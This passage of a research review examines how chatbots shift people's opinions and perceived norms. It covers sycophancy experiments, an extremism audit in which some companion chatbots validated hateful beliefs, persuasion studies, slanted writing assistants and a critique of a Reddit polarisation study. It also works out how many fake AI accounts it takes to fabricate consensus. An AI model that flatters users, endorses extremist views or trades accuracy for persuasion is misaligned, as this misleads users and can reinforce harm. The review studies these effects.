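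In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. Those who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute.

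These judgments depended on whether the reply endorsed people's behaviour. They did not change when the reply had a warm, human-sounding style, or when people were told that the advice came from a person instead of an AI. Making chatbots sound less friendly would therefore probably not solve the problem.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers also measured attitudes right after the conversation, and they studied personal disputes, such as a quarrel with a friend, rather than political beliefs. Still, flattery had more effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. If the same is true in politics, people who consider a chatbot impartial may take its agreement with their opinions as independent confirmation.

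Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher and said they were more likely to come back for advice. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives companies little reason to fix the problem. A developer that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could unintentionally make it more flattering.

### Do private chats radicalise people?

A chatbot that always agrees would not object, as friends sometimes do, when a person's views become extreme. This concern prompted *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. The institute's analysts posed as people drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, some merely curious, some already convinced and some wanting to act. They held conversations of up to ten messages with ten chatbots and scored each reply from 1 (no risk)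 to 5 (critical risk). Replies that clearly reinforced harmful beliefs scored at least 4.

| Chatbots | Replies | Scored 4 or 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mainstream general-purpose chatbots | 1,080 | 21 | 1.9% |
| Three AI companions | 540 | 33 | 6.1% |
| Arya, from the far-right-friendly platform Gab | 180 | 162 | 90% |

AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. One of them, Nomi, produced 22 of the 33 high-risk companion replies, and sometimes rejected an extremist claim early in a conversation but adopted it by the tenth message. ChatGPT and Claude produced no high-risk replies, and Claude consistently calmed conversations down. High-risk replies endorsed conspiracy theories more often than they encouraged violence.

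Milder agreement was more common, with about a fifth of replies from the nine mainstream systems accepting the user's framing without challenging it. Average risk in these systems rose from 1.6 on the first message to 2.1 on the tenth, so a test that asks a single question could make a chatbot look safer than it is. The count of replies that actively encouraged extremism is less reliable because the report's text gives 48 for mainstream systems, but its tables add up to 25.

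These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive such replies, because the analysts chose extremist subjects and departed from their script to push harder when they noticed a weakness. They also set up the companions to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may explain part of the gap between companions and other chatbots. Above all, the users were invented, so the tests can show what some chatbots will say to an extremist but not whether such replies turn anyone into one.

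Documented cases involve real people but have other weaknesses. In the best-known case, a man planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor in 2021 after long conversations with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. Dukić and colleagues write that the chatbot validated his growing belief that the killing would be moral, though it did not explicitly advocate terrorism. They also mention a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in which the attackers had experimented with AI while planning. Those two cases are weaker evidence that chatbots radicalise people, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack may have become an extremist somewhere else.

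Nobody can know what the man in the Windsor case would have done without Replika. Cases like his come to light because of the violence. Nobody has counted the people who had similar conversations and did nothing, or the people a chatbot talked out of extremism. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on whether such conversations lead to action. Estimating how often they do would require a representative sample of real conversations and evidence of what the users believed beforehand and did afterwards.

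## Do people's views, and their sense of what may be said, change after reading AI text?

Researchers test how AI text affects opinions by randomly assigning some people to read it, talk to a chatbot or write with one, and comparing their opinions with those of people who did something else.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults and told 19 models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Grok 3 moved them 9.1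 points.

The researchers contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

Most of the persuasion came from facts, or from claims that looked like facts. Models told to provide plenty of information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

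Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that reading AI-written messages, without any conversation, changed people's attitudes to policies as divisive as an assault weapons ban. Findings differ on how much conversation adds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

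Talking to a chatbot can also change people's opinions of politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. The models tested are no longer current, and the title of a newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that AI is now more persuasive than people who persuade for a living.

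### Chatbots with a hidden slant

A company could give its chatbot a political slant without telling it to persuade anyone. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of such a slant on 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without knowing that it might be biased.

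In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All four changes differed reliably from those in the neutral group.

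The other task covered obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. People again often moved towards the chatbot's side when it favoured the other party. But the conservative chatbot did not reliably increase Republicans' support for conservative causes, perhaps because that support was already high. On liberal causes, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had also moved supporters of both parties to the left. So even a chatbot with no assigned slant can influence opinion.

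About 54% of the people who had a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This seems to conflict with *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Fisher and colleagues could not randomly assign who noticed the slant, and people who notice may differ in other ways from those who don't. Their groups were also so small that they could have missed a modest effect. They measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, so how long the changes lasted is unknown.

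### Writing with a slanted assistant

Many people use AI to help them express an opinion rather than form one. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were early to show that this can also change the opinion, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges rated, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

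Four of the same researchers worked on a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an autocomplete tool that suggested arguments in favour. Those who used the tool ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the tool's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on a third group, so something about writing alongside the tool seems to matter.

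Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so of users who accepted none of the suggestions. This finding is weaker than the others because those users chose not to accept any, and the first experiment did not record their earlier opinions. In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

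Few participants noticed the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, didn't reduce its effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings did reduce the bias that people picked up from an AI while classifying tissue samples. But people who distrust the AI in that task can look more carefully at the sample to find the correct classification, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has no correct answer to check against.

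Co-writing is important because it affects two links in the feedback loop: the assistant changes what the writer thinks, and its slant goes directly into the text the writer publishes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear how long the change in opinion lasts.

### DeliberationBench

In each of those experiments, researchers gave the AI a side. But in *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied what happens when people discuss policy with an ordinary chatbot. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 policy topics, which together covered 65 proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

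About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, people's ratings of a proposal changed by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that change occurs because people don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes with those in four deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the proposals in small groups and questions experts. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in the chatbot conversations as in the polls. The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so the discussion of policy must have been responsible. The six models influenced people in much the same way.

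These results are reassuring about the direction of chatbots' influence if one trusts deliberative polls as a standard, but less reassuring about polarisation. The polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, whereas the gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). People's opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not reliably more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because a chatbot is less likely than a political opponent to disagree with someone, but they did not test this. They also left out immigration, because the facts had changed since the polls, so the study provides little evidence on one of the subjects where norms are changing fastest.

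### How a small bias can grow

People can also learn a bias from AI without reading any arguments. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task unrelated to politics. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

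The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups, so a bias of 3 points had become one of 15. New participants first judged the faces without the system and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. On each of 300 further trials, they gave their own answer before seeing the system's. They chose "more sad" on 56.3% of those trials overall, and on 61.4% in the last block. Because they answered first, they had learned the system's bias rather than simply copying its answers.

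The first step, from 3 points to 15, happened because the human judgements were inconsistent. If the faces carried no usable information and 53% of the training answers were "more sad", a system rewarded for matching as many answers as possible should always say "more sad", because it would then be right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the system on random answers with a 3-point tilt, and it answered "more sad" for every group. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points.

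To explain the second step, the researchers varied where the answers came from and where participants believed they came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points |

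The value in the last row is not reliably different from zero. People learned most from answers that came from an AI and were labeled as AI-generated, partly because the AI was more biased and partly because they deferred to it.

The system multiplied the human bias by about 5, and people took on about 42% of the system's bias. If their new judgements went unchanged into the next system's training data, g in the toy feedback loop described earlier would be about 2.1, well above the level at which the loop grows without limit.

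Politics differs from this task in several ways, most of which make g smaller. Participants had no stake in whether a face was sad, they saw the system's answer hundreds of times in a row, and they had no friends or newspapers telling them otherwise. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that has learned that 53% of writers favour a policy need not favour it every time. Post-training may make it more likely to do so, though. When Gemini and GPT-5-mini imitated survey respondents, they chose the most popular answer far more often than people did.

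One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments dealt with something closer to a social norm. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men, although only 44% of American financial managers are men of any race. Participants who were shown these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The pictures changed people's sense of what is normal without containing any argument, and political text could presumably do the same.

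### What people think others believe

The political experiments above measured participants' own opinions. Beliefs about what others think can change separately, as they did among the Britons who heard the challenged interview in Bolet and Foos's study, and an experiment that measured only people's own opinions would not have detected that change.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one person in each online political argument had an AI assistant that suggested messages. Both people became more willing to let their opponents express and promote their views in public, but their policy positions did not change.

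The evidence on perceived norms is thinner and mostly indirect. The most relevant findings are about how AI changes the impression a writer makes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 Britons to write paragraphs on political propositions. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full text. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

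About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI, but also less angry. If many people post AI-assisted opinions, readers may conclude that the public is more divided than it is, even if nobody has changed their mind. Because both sides would look more extreme but neither would look more popular, this might increase perceived polarisation more than it loosened any particular norm.

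Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to be most faithful cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%. They liked sounding confident, and confident writing also sounds more extreme.

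But the readers in Röttger and colleagues' study judged individual writers, not the public. To measure a chatbot's effect on perceived norms directly, researchers could adapt Bursztyn and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment. They would randomly assign people to discuss immigration with an ordinary chatbot, to discuss it with one that also quoted an accurate local poll, or to talk with a chatbot only about travel. Afterwards, participants would estimate how many of their neighbours hold an anti-immigration view and how many would disapprove of someone who expressed it publicly, and they would be paid for accurate guesses. They would then make the same donation choice as in Pittsburgh, half in private and half in public.

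A chatbot that changed people's opinions would raise both public and private donations, while one that changed only perceived norms would raise only public donations. A study with fewer than 200 people in each group would usually detect a rise in public donations as large as the one in Pittsburgh, from 20% to 33%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 24% would take about 1,700 people per group. Contacting participants again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

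### Fabricated consensus

Someone who wants a view to seem common could also use AI to run accounts that express it. The larger the conversation, the more accounts this takes. If N real people are commenting and a share p of them hold the view, raising the apparent share to q takes N(q − p)/(1 − q) fake commenters. In a thread with 100 real people, five of whom hold the view, 36 fake accounts would raise its apparent share to 30%, and 90 would raise it to half.

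Far fewer fake accounts are needed to make a view look like the majority's if it is already fairly common. In Pittsburgh, believing that 50.1% of local voters held anti-immigrant views, rather than 42.6%, was associated with a large rise in public donations. About 15 fake accounts expressing such views for every 100 real people would produce the same difference in a thread. This assumes that readers judge public opinion by counting accounts, that they don't suspect any are fake, and that everyone posts equally often, though a program can easily post more than a person.

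Schroeder and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) that language models remove the main weakness of older fake accounts, which tended to repeat the same text and so were easy to detect. A group of AI agents can maintain distinct personalities, join communities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond, so that their agreement looks independent. The researchers base this argument on what AI systems can do, and do not measure how many of these groups exist or whether these groups change norms.

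In 2024, researchers at Clemson University described a cruder version, a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write replies supporting Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Counts of such networks include only those that someone has caught, and the most convincing ones are the hardest to catch. Even a complete count would not show whether readers had mistaken the accounts for public opinion.

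### From paid participants to ordinary users

Almost all of this evidence comes from paid participants who had to read the text or talk to the chatbot, and most gave their opinions minutes later. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a political message, leave a conversation that annoys them or hear the other side soon afterwards. Writers may also edit more carefully when their reputation is at stake.

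Suppose a persuasive conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 4 of those points remain after a month, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found. If the 15% of American adults who at least sometimes get news from chatbots each had one such conversation, all in the same direction, the average opinion of American adults would still be shifted by about 0.6 points after a month. The real effect of one conversation each should be smaller, because ordinary chatbots are not instructed to persuade everyone of the same thing.

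Other factors could make the total larger. People use chatbots repeatedly, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment the bias grew with exposure. The effects of different companies' chatbots may not cancel out, since all six in DeliberationBench influenced people similarly. A chatbot's ordinary writing style can also be persuasive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 304 Americans shown AI replies, detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, and many chatbots write this way. Small shifts can also matter when the public is evenly divided. Mor Naaman, who worked on the co-writing experiments, told Science News that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change an election's outcome.

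## Has online political discussion changed since ChatGPT?

Experiments show that AI can change what people think and write, but they don't measure how much it has done so in ordinary life. One way to find out is to compare political discussions from before and after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is difficult because the news, the season and the people taking part change too.

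### Polarisation on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, by Gavin Wang and colleagues, makes this comparison for r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political discussion. The researchers collected 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people from the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release and from the same months a year earlier, which serve as a control. Subtracting the control year's change from the launch year's should remove any usual shift in people's politics between autumn and winter and leave the effect of ChatGPT.

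The researchers gave each comment a slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence", for example, was more common among Democrats and "gas prices" among Republicans. They then averaged the scores of each user's comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021, and classified users below zero as liberal-leaning and those above zero as conservative-leaning.

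After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning users moved 0.0030 to the left and conservative-leaning users moved 0.0026 to the right, compared with the control year. Comments also became less hostile. The researchers conclude that ideological polarisation rose while affective polarisation fell. They attribute the rise to sycophancy, because replies they classified as ChatGPT's tended to match the slant of the text being answered.

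Both shifts are less than a tenth of the standard deviation of 0.035. The researchers call them substantial because they would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, presumably because they contain none of the listed phrases, so even a tiny shift from zero moves a comment past many others.

The scores are also a crude measure of politics. Someone who complains about gas prices and someone who mocks the complaint would both look conservative. The August 2026 version of the study compares the scores with seven other automated measures of political leaning, and none explains even 0.1% of the variation. The scores attribute 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning users and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, although r/politics has a reputation for leaning left.

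### Which year changed?

The study's estimate compares the launch year with a control year, and the change in each can be calculated from its main table. In the launch year, liberal-leaning users moved by 0.0029 − 0.0030 = −0.0001, and conservative-leaning users by −0.0029 + 0.0026 = −0.0003. Both groups therefore moved very slightly left, and the gap between them hardly changed. Almost the whole estimate comes from the control year, when both groups moved 0.0029 towards the centre. The study found that this movement did not happen again after ChatGPT's release.

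The movement was probably regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme result usually owe part of it to luck, so they tend to be closer to average the next time. The control year's "before" months (September to November 2021) fall inside the period the researchers used to sort users into liberals and conservatives.

Suppose 100 users have no political leaning. In autumn 2021 each writes one comment, and by chance 50 mention gas prices (+1) and 50 mention gun violence (−1). A researcher labels the gas-price group conservative and the gun-violence group liberal. In every later season, each user again picks one of the two subjects at random, so both groups average about zero.

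| Average score | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Liberals" | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Conservatives" | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first year, the "liberals" move by +1 and the "conservatives" by −1. In the second year, neither group moves. Subtracting the first year's changes from the second's gives −1 for the "liberals" and +1 for the "conservatives". The comparison appears to show that something polarised these users in the second year, although their politics never changed.

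Real users have political views, so the effect on them should be weaker, but their scores follow the same pattern. The next table shows how much closer to the centre each group was than in autumn 2021. The first two rows come from a test in which the researchers moved the supposed release date back a year, on the assumption that the rest of the design stayed the same.

| Three months beginning | Liberal-leaning users | Conservative-leaning users |
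|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 0.0049 | 0.0019 |
| December 2020 | 0.0046 | 0.0020 |
| September 2021 (used for sorting) | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| September 2022 | 0.0043 | 0.0020 |
| December 2022 (after ChatGPT) | 0.0042 | 0.0023 |

Both groups looked most extreme in the one autumn that helped to determine their labels.

Regression to the mean would also explain who seemed to change most. The estimated effect was nearly four times as large among infrequent commenters as among frequent ones, and larger still among the third of users with the most extreme scores. The researchers suggest that infrequent commenters had started using ChatGPT. But an average of a few comments varies more by chance than an average of many, so it should move further back towards the mean. In the launch year, infrequent commenters on both sides moved towards the centre, by 0.0002 or less.

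The same problem affects the finding that frequent commenters became more active. They posted about 2.5 fewer comments a month after ChatGPT's release than before it. The study reports this as an increase because the drop was larger in the control year, about 5 comments a month, just after the period in which the researchers selected them as frequent commenters.

This explanation is an inference from the published tables, and confirming it would require reanalysing the comments. The researchers could sort users by what they wrote before September 2021, so that any regression to the mean would largely be over before the comparison began. If the polarisation remained, the explanation would be wrong.

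### Do the falsification tests help?

Gavin Wang and colleagues checked for other explanations by repeating the analysis with three false release dates: one year early, six months early, and 8 November 2022, the day of the midterm elections. None of the tests showed liberals moving left and conservatives moving right. This is good evidence that r/politics was not already polarising steadily and that the midterms did not cause the result.

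However, a false date should also give an estimate near zero, and two of the three tests gave effects about as large as the main one but in the opposite direction.

| False release date | Liberal-leaning users | Conservative-leaning users |
|---|---|---|
| One year early | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months early | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm election day | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

Regression to the mean would produce all three results, including the first two rows, which the researchers read as ruling out an earlier trend towards polarisation. Moving the date back a year puts autumn 2021 in the test year instead of the control year, which reverses the signs. Moving it back six months makes the sorting period start at almost the same time as the control year's "after" months. Users in the control year then seem to become more extreme, which makes those in the test year seem more moderate by comparison.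 In the midterm test, the control weeks all fall inside the sorting period, so there should be little effect.

A week-by-week analysis found little change before ChatGPT's release and polarisation immediately after it. However, regression to the mean would also produce a sudden change at the same point, because the sorting period ended on 1 December 2021, one day after the control year's cut-off date.

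The August 2026 version keeps the main estimates and adds that they show "a relative deviation from the baseline trend rather than an absolute divergence". It describes the control year's movement as seasonal. But if users became more moderate every winter, the scores should also have shifted in the winter of 2020–21, and they barely moved. The study therefore provides little evidence that ChatGPT polarised r/politics, though a measure this crude could have missed a real change.

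### Which comments did ChatGPT write?

At least some users posted ChatGPT's answers. One comment began, "Here's ChatGPT's take on what Republicans should be thinking". Most people don't say when they are posting ChatGPT's answers, so the researchers relied on a detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and published in 2019. It estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. In the January version of the study, the researchers counted replies that scored below 30% as ChatGPT's.

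The median score of all comments was only 16.5%, so this rule would attribute more than half of them to ChatGPT, even though three of the four three-month periods in the collection came before its release. The August version describes the cut-off as the "30 percentile", which would label about 30% of comments as AI-assisted regardless of how many actually were.

Other research suggests that the true share was far smaller. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector rated only 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts as more likely AI-written than human. Nearly three-quarters of the r/politics comments would meet that threshold. Length may partly explain the difference, because detectors work worst on short texts and the median r/politics comment has 21 words.

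In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) used a different detector on comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 51 Reddit forums. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%. On r/politics, the monthly share of such comments never exceeded 1.28% from 2022 to 2024, and discussion forums had some of the lowest shares of any forum type. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate, so the real share was probably higher, but still far below half.

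When AI text is this rare, even a good detector flags mostly human writing. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 100 of 10,000 comments, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 90 comments by ChatGPT and 495 by people, so about 85% of the flagged comments would be written by people.

The scores also give little sign that infrequent commenters took up ChatGPT. Their average "human" score rose by 0.7 to 0.8 points after ChatGPT's release. The study reports a fall of about one percentage point relative to the control year because the score had risen more the year before.

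Low-scoring replies also matched the slant of the posts they answered. But these replies were longer on average, and a long reply in a thread about gas prices is more likely to repeat the phrase "gas prices". It would then get the same conservative score as the thread, regardless of who wrote it or what they believed. Chatbots do tend to agree with people, so the proposed mechanism is plausible. Running the same analysis on replies from 2021 would help test it. If low-scoring replies already matched their threads then, ChatGPT cannot be the reason.

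### Did the discussion become more civil?

The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger because the fall happened in the year ChatGPT launched. Hostility scores fell by 0.0041 among liberal-leaning users and 0.0045 among conservative-leaning ones, or between 3% and 4% of a standard deviation. Toxicity fell by a smaller fraction of a standard deviation, and the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

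ChatGPT may not have caused the decline in hostility, though. The months before its release included most of a midterm campaign, and the control year had no midterms, so people may simply have calmed down after the election. The falsification tests covered only political slant, not hostility. The researchers believe that infrequent commenters used ChatGPT more than frequent ones, so if its polite text were responsible, hostility should have fallen more among infrequent commenters. Instead, it fell about equally in both groups within the launch year, and relative to the control year it fell roughly three times as much among frequent commenters.

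The August version reports that hostility also fell in comments classified as human, and concludes that ChatGPT made people themselves more civil. The end of the campaign would explain the drop just as well. Among conservative-leaning users, hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. These users became slightly more polite to both groups, so the drop is weak evidence that the two sides disliked each other less.

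### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

AI could also affect public discussion by influencing people who never paste in its text. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for this influence in speech, where people are less likely to be reading out an AI's words. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Half of the episodes came from before 2022 and half from after.

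The researchers searched for 34 words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", and found 20 of them. Fourteen had become more common and six less common. On a weighted average, use of these words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, from 1.5 to 3.5 per million words. The rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm", another word chatbots supposedly overuse, became less common.

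Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change. Many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because podcasters now talk about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's show also rose from about 21% of all the words studied in the earlier period to 31% in the later one, so part of the increase could reflect the vocabulary of one host and his guests.

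If chatbots did cause the change, they would be adding these words to public speech rather than echoing it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that models overuse these words because of post-training on human feedback, not because of their training text. Podcasters would then be picking up words preferred by the people who rated chatbots' answers.

People can also react against a chatbot's habits. In the first quarter of 2025, "delve" appeared about 15 times per million words in medical abstracts, down from about 22 the year before. Anderson and colleagues speculate that writers had begun to associate the word with AI. None of the words expresses a political position, so their spread shows at most that a chatbot's style can influence how people speak, and leaves open whether its politics can too.

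### What happens when people discuss politics with AI tools?

An experiment avoids the need to find a fair comparison year. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a forum resembling Reddit. Each group discussed three subjects for ten minutes each: whether cats or dogs are better, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one tool built on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies.

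All four tools made people's comments longer. People with the chat assistant averaged 29 words per comment, compared with 19 for those without AI. But comments in every AI condition received more dislikes, and participants rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality when they had the chat assistant or the conversation starters. Participants often described the AI's text as generic or robotic.

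The reply tool always offered one reply that agreed with the previous comment, one that was neutral and one that disagreed. People chose the agreeing reply 51.3% of the time when discussing basic income and 43.3% when discussing cats and dogs, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. People's preference for agreement can therefore make AI-assisted replies lean that way even when the tool offers disagreement equally often. This could explain agreeable threads without sycophancy, although the choices do not show whether people would have agreed less without the tool.

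The experiment also shows that a detector could miss much of AI's influence. Only 13% to 16% of comments from people with the chat assistant directly overlapped with its text, because people mostly used it to find ideas, check facts or clarify a point. But three short discussions, only one of them political, cannot show whether such tools change a community's norms. The researchers measured how people took part and how they judged the discussion, but did not measure whether their views on basic income moved apart.

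### How much online text does AI write?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate for the web as a whole. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, covering January 2019 to August 2026. By the end of that period, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

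The researchers corrected their estimates for two kinds of detector error. They measured how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost no text was AI-written. They also tested the detectors on texts of known origin to see how much AI writing they missed. The Reddit researchers could have checked their own detector against the 2021 comments in much the same way.

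AI text is much more common on some parts of the web than others:

| Type of page, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important links | 27.5% |

Sites in the two least connected groups account for about four-fifths of the growth. They are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville. Most of this text therefore has little to do with politics, and many people probably never see it. News contains less AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of American newspapers from summer 2025 that found signs of AI use in about 9% of articles, mainly at small local outlets.

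These shares limit how far AI text can directly move the average of what is online. Suppose AI text leaned 10 points further to one side than human text. If it made up 24% of pages, it would move the average page by 2.4 points. If it made up 1.28% of comments, the peak that La Cava and colleagues found among long comments on r/politics, it would move the average comment by 0.13 points. Neither figure includes any influence AI has on what people write themselves. The 2.4-point figure is probably too high for politics, because a page that AI only edited may still express its author's views.

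The pages that chatbots retrieve may contain more AI text than the web as a whole. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering a fixed set of questions. The detector classified 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The web study used a different detector and selection of pages, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if the detector was roughly right, language models wrote a large part of what ChatGPT draws on when it searches the web.

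## Can a small slant grow when AI edits or explains people's posts?

Some people draft a post, ask a chatbot to polish it and publish the result, which readers take as the writer's own opinion. If AI edits many posts and moves most of them slightly in the same direction, the public will seem to lean further that way than it does. Readers may then adjust their own views and write their next posts accordingly, and AI may edit those posts too.

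Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured the slant that models add when they edit text and worked out how that slant might spread through a social network. They also audited a feature on X in which Grok explains other people's posts.

### What happens to a post when AI improves it

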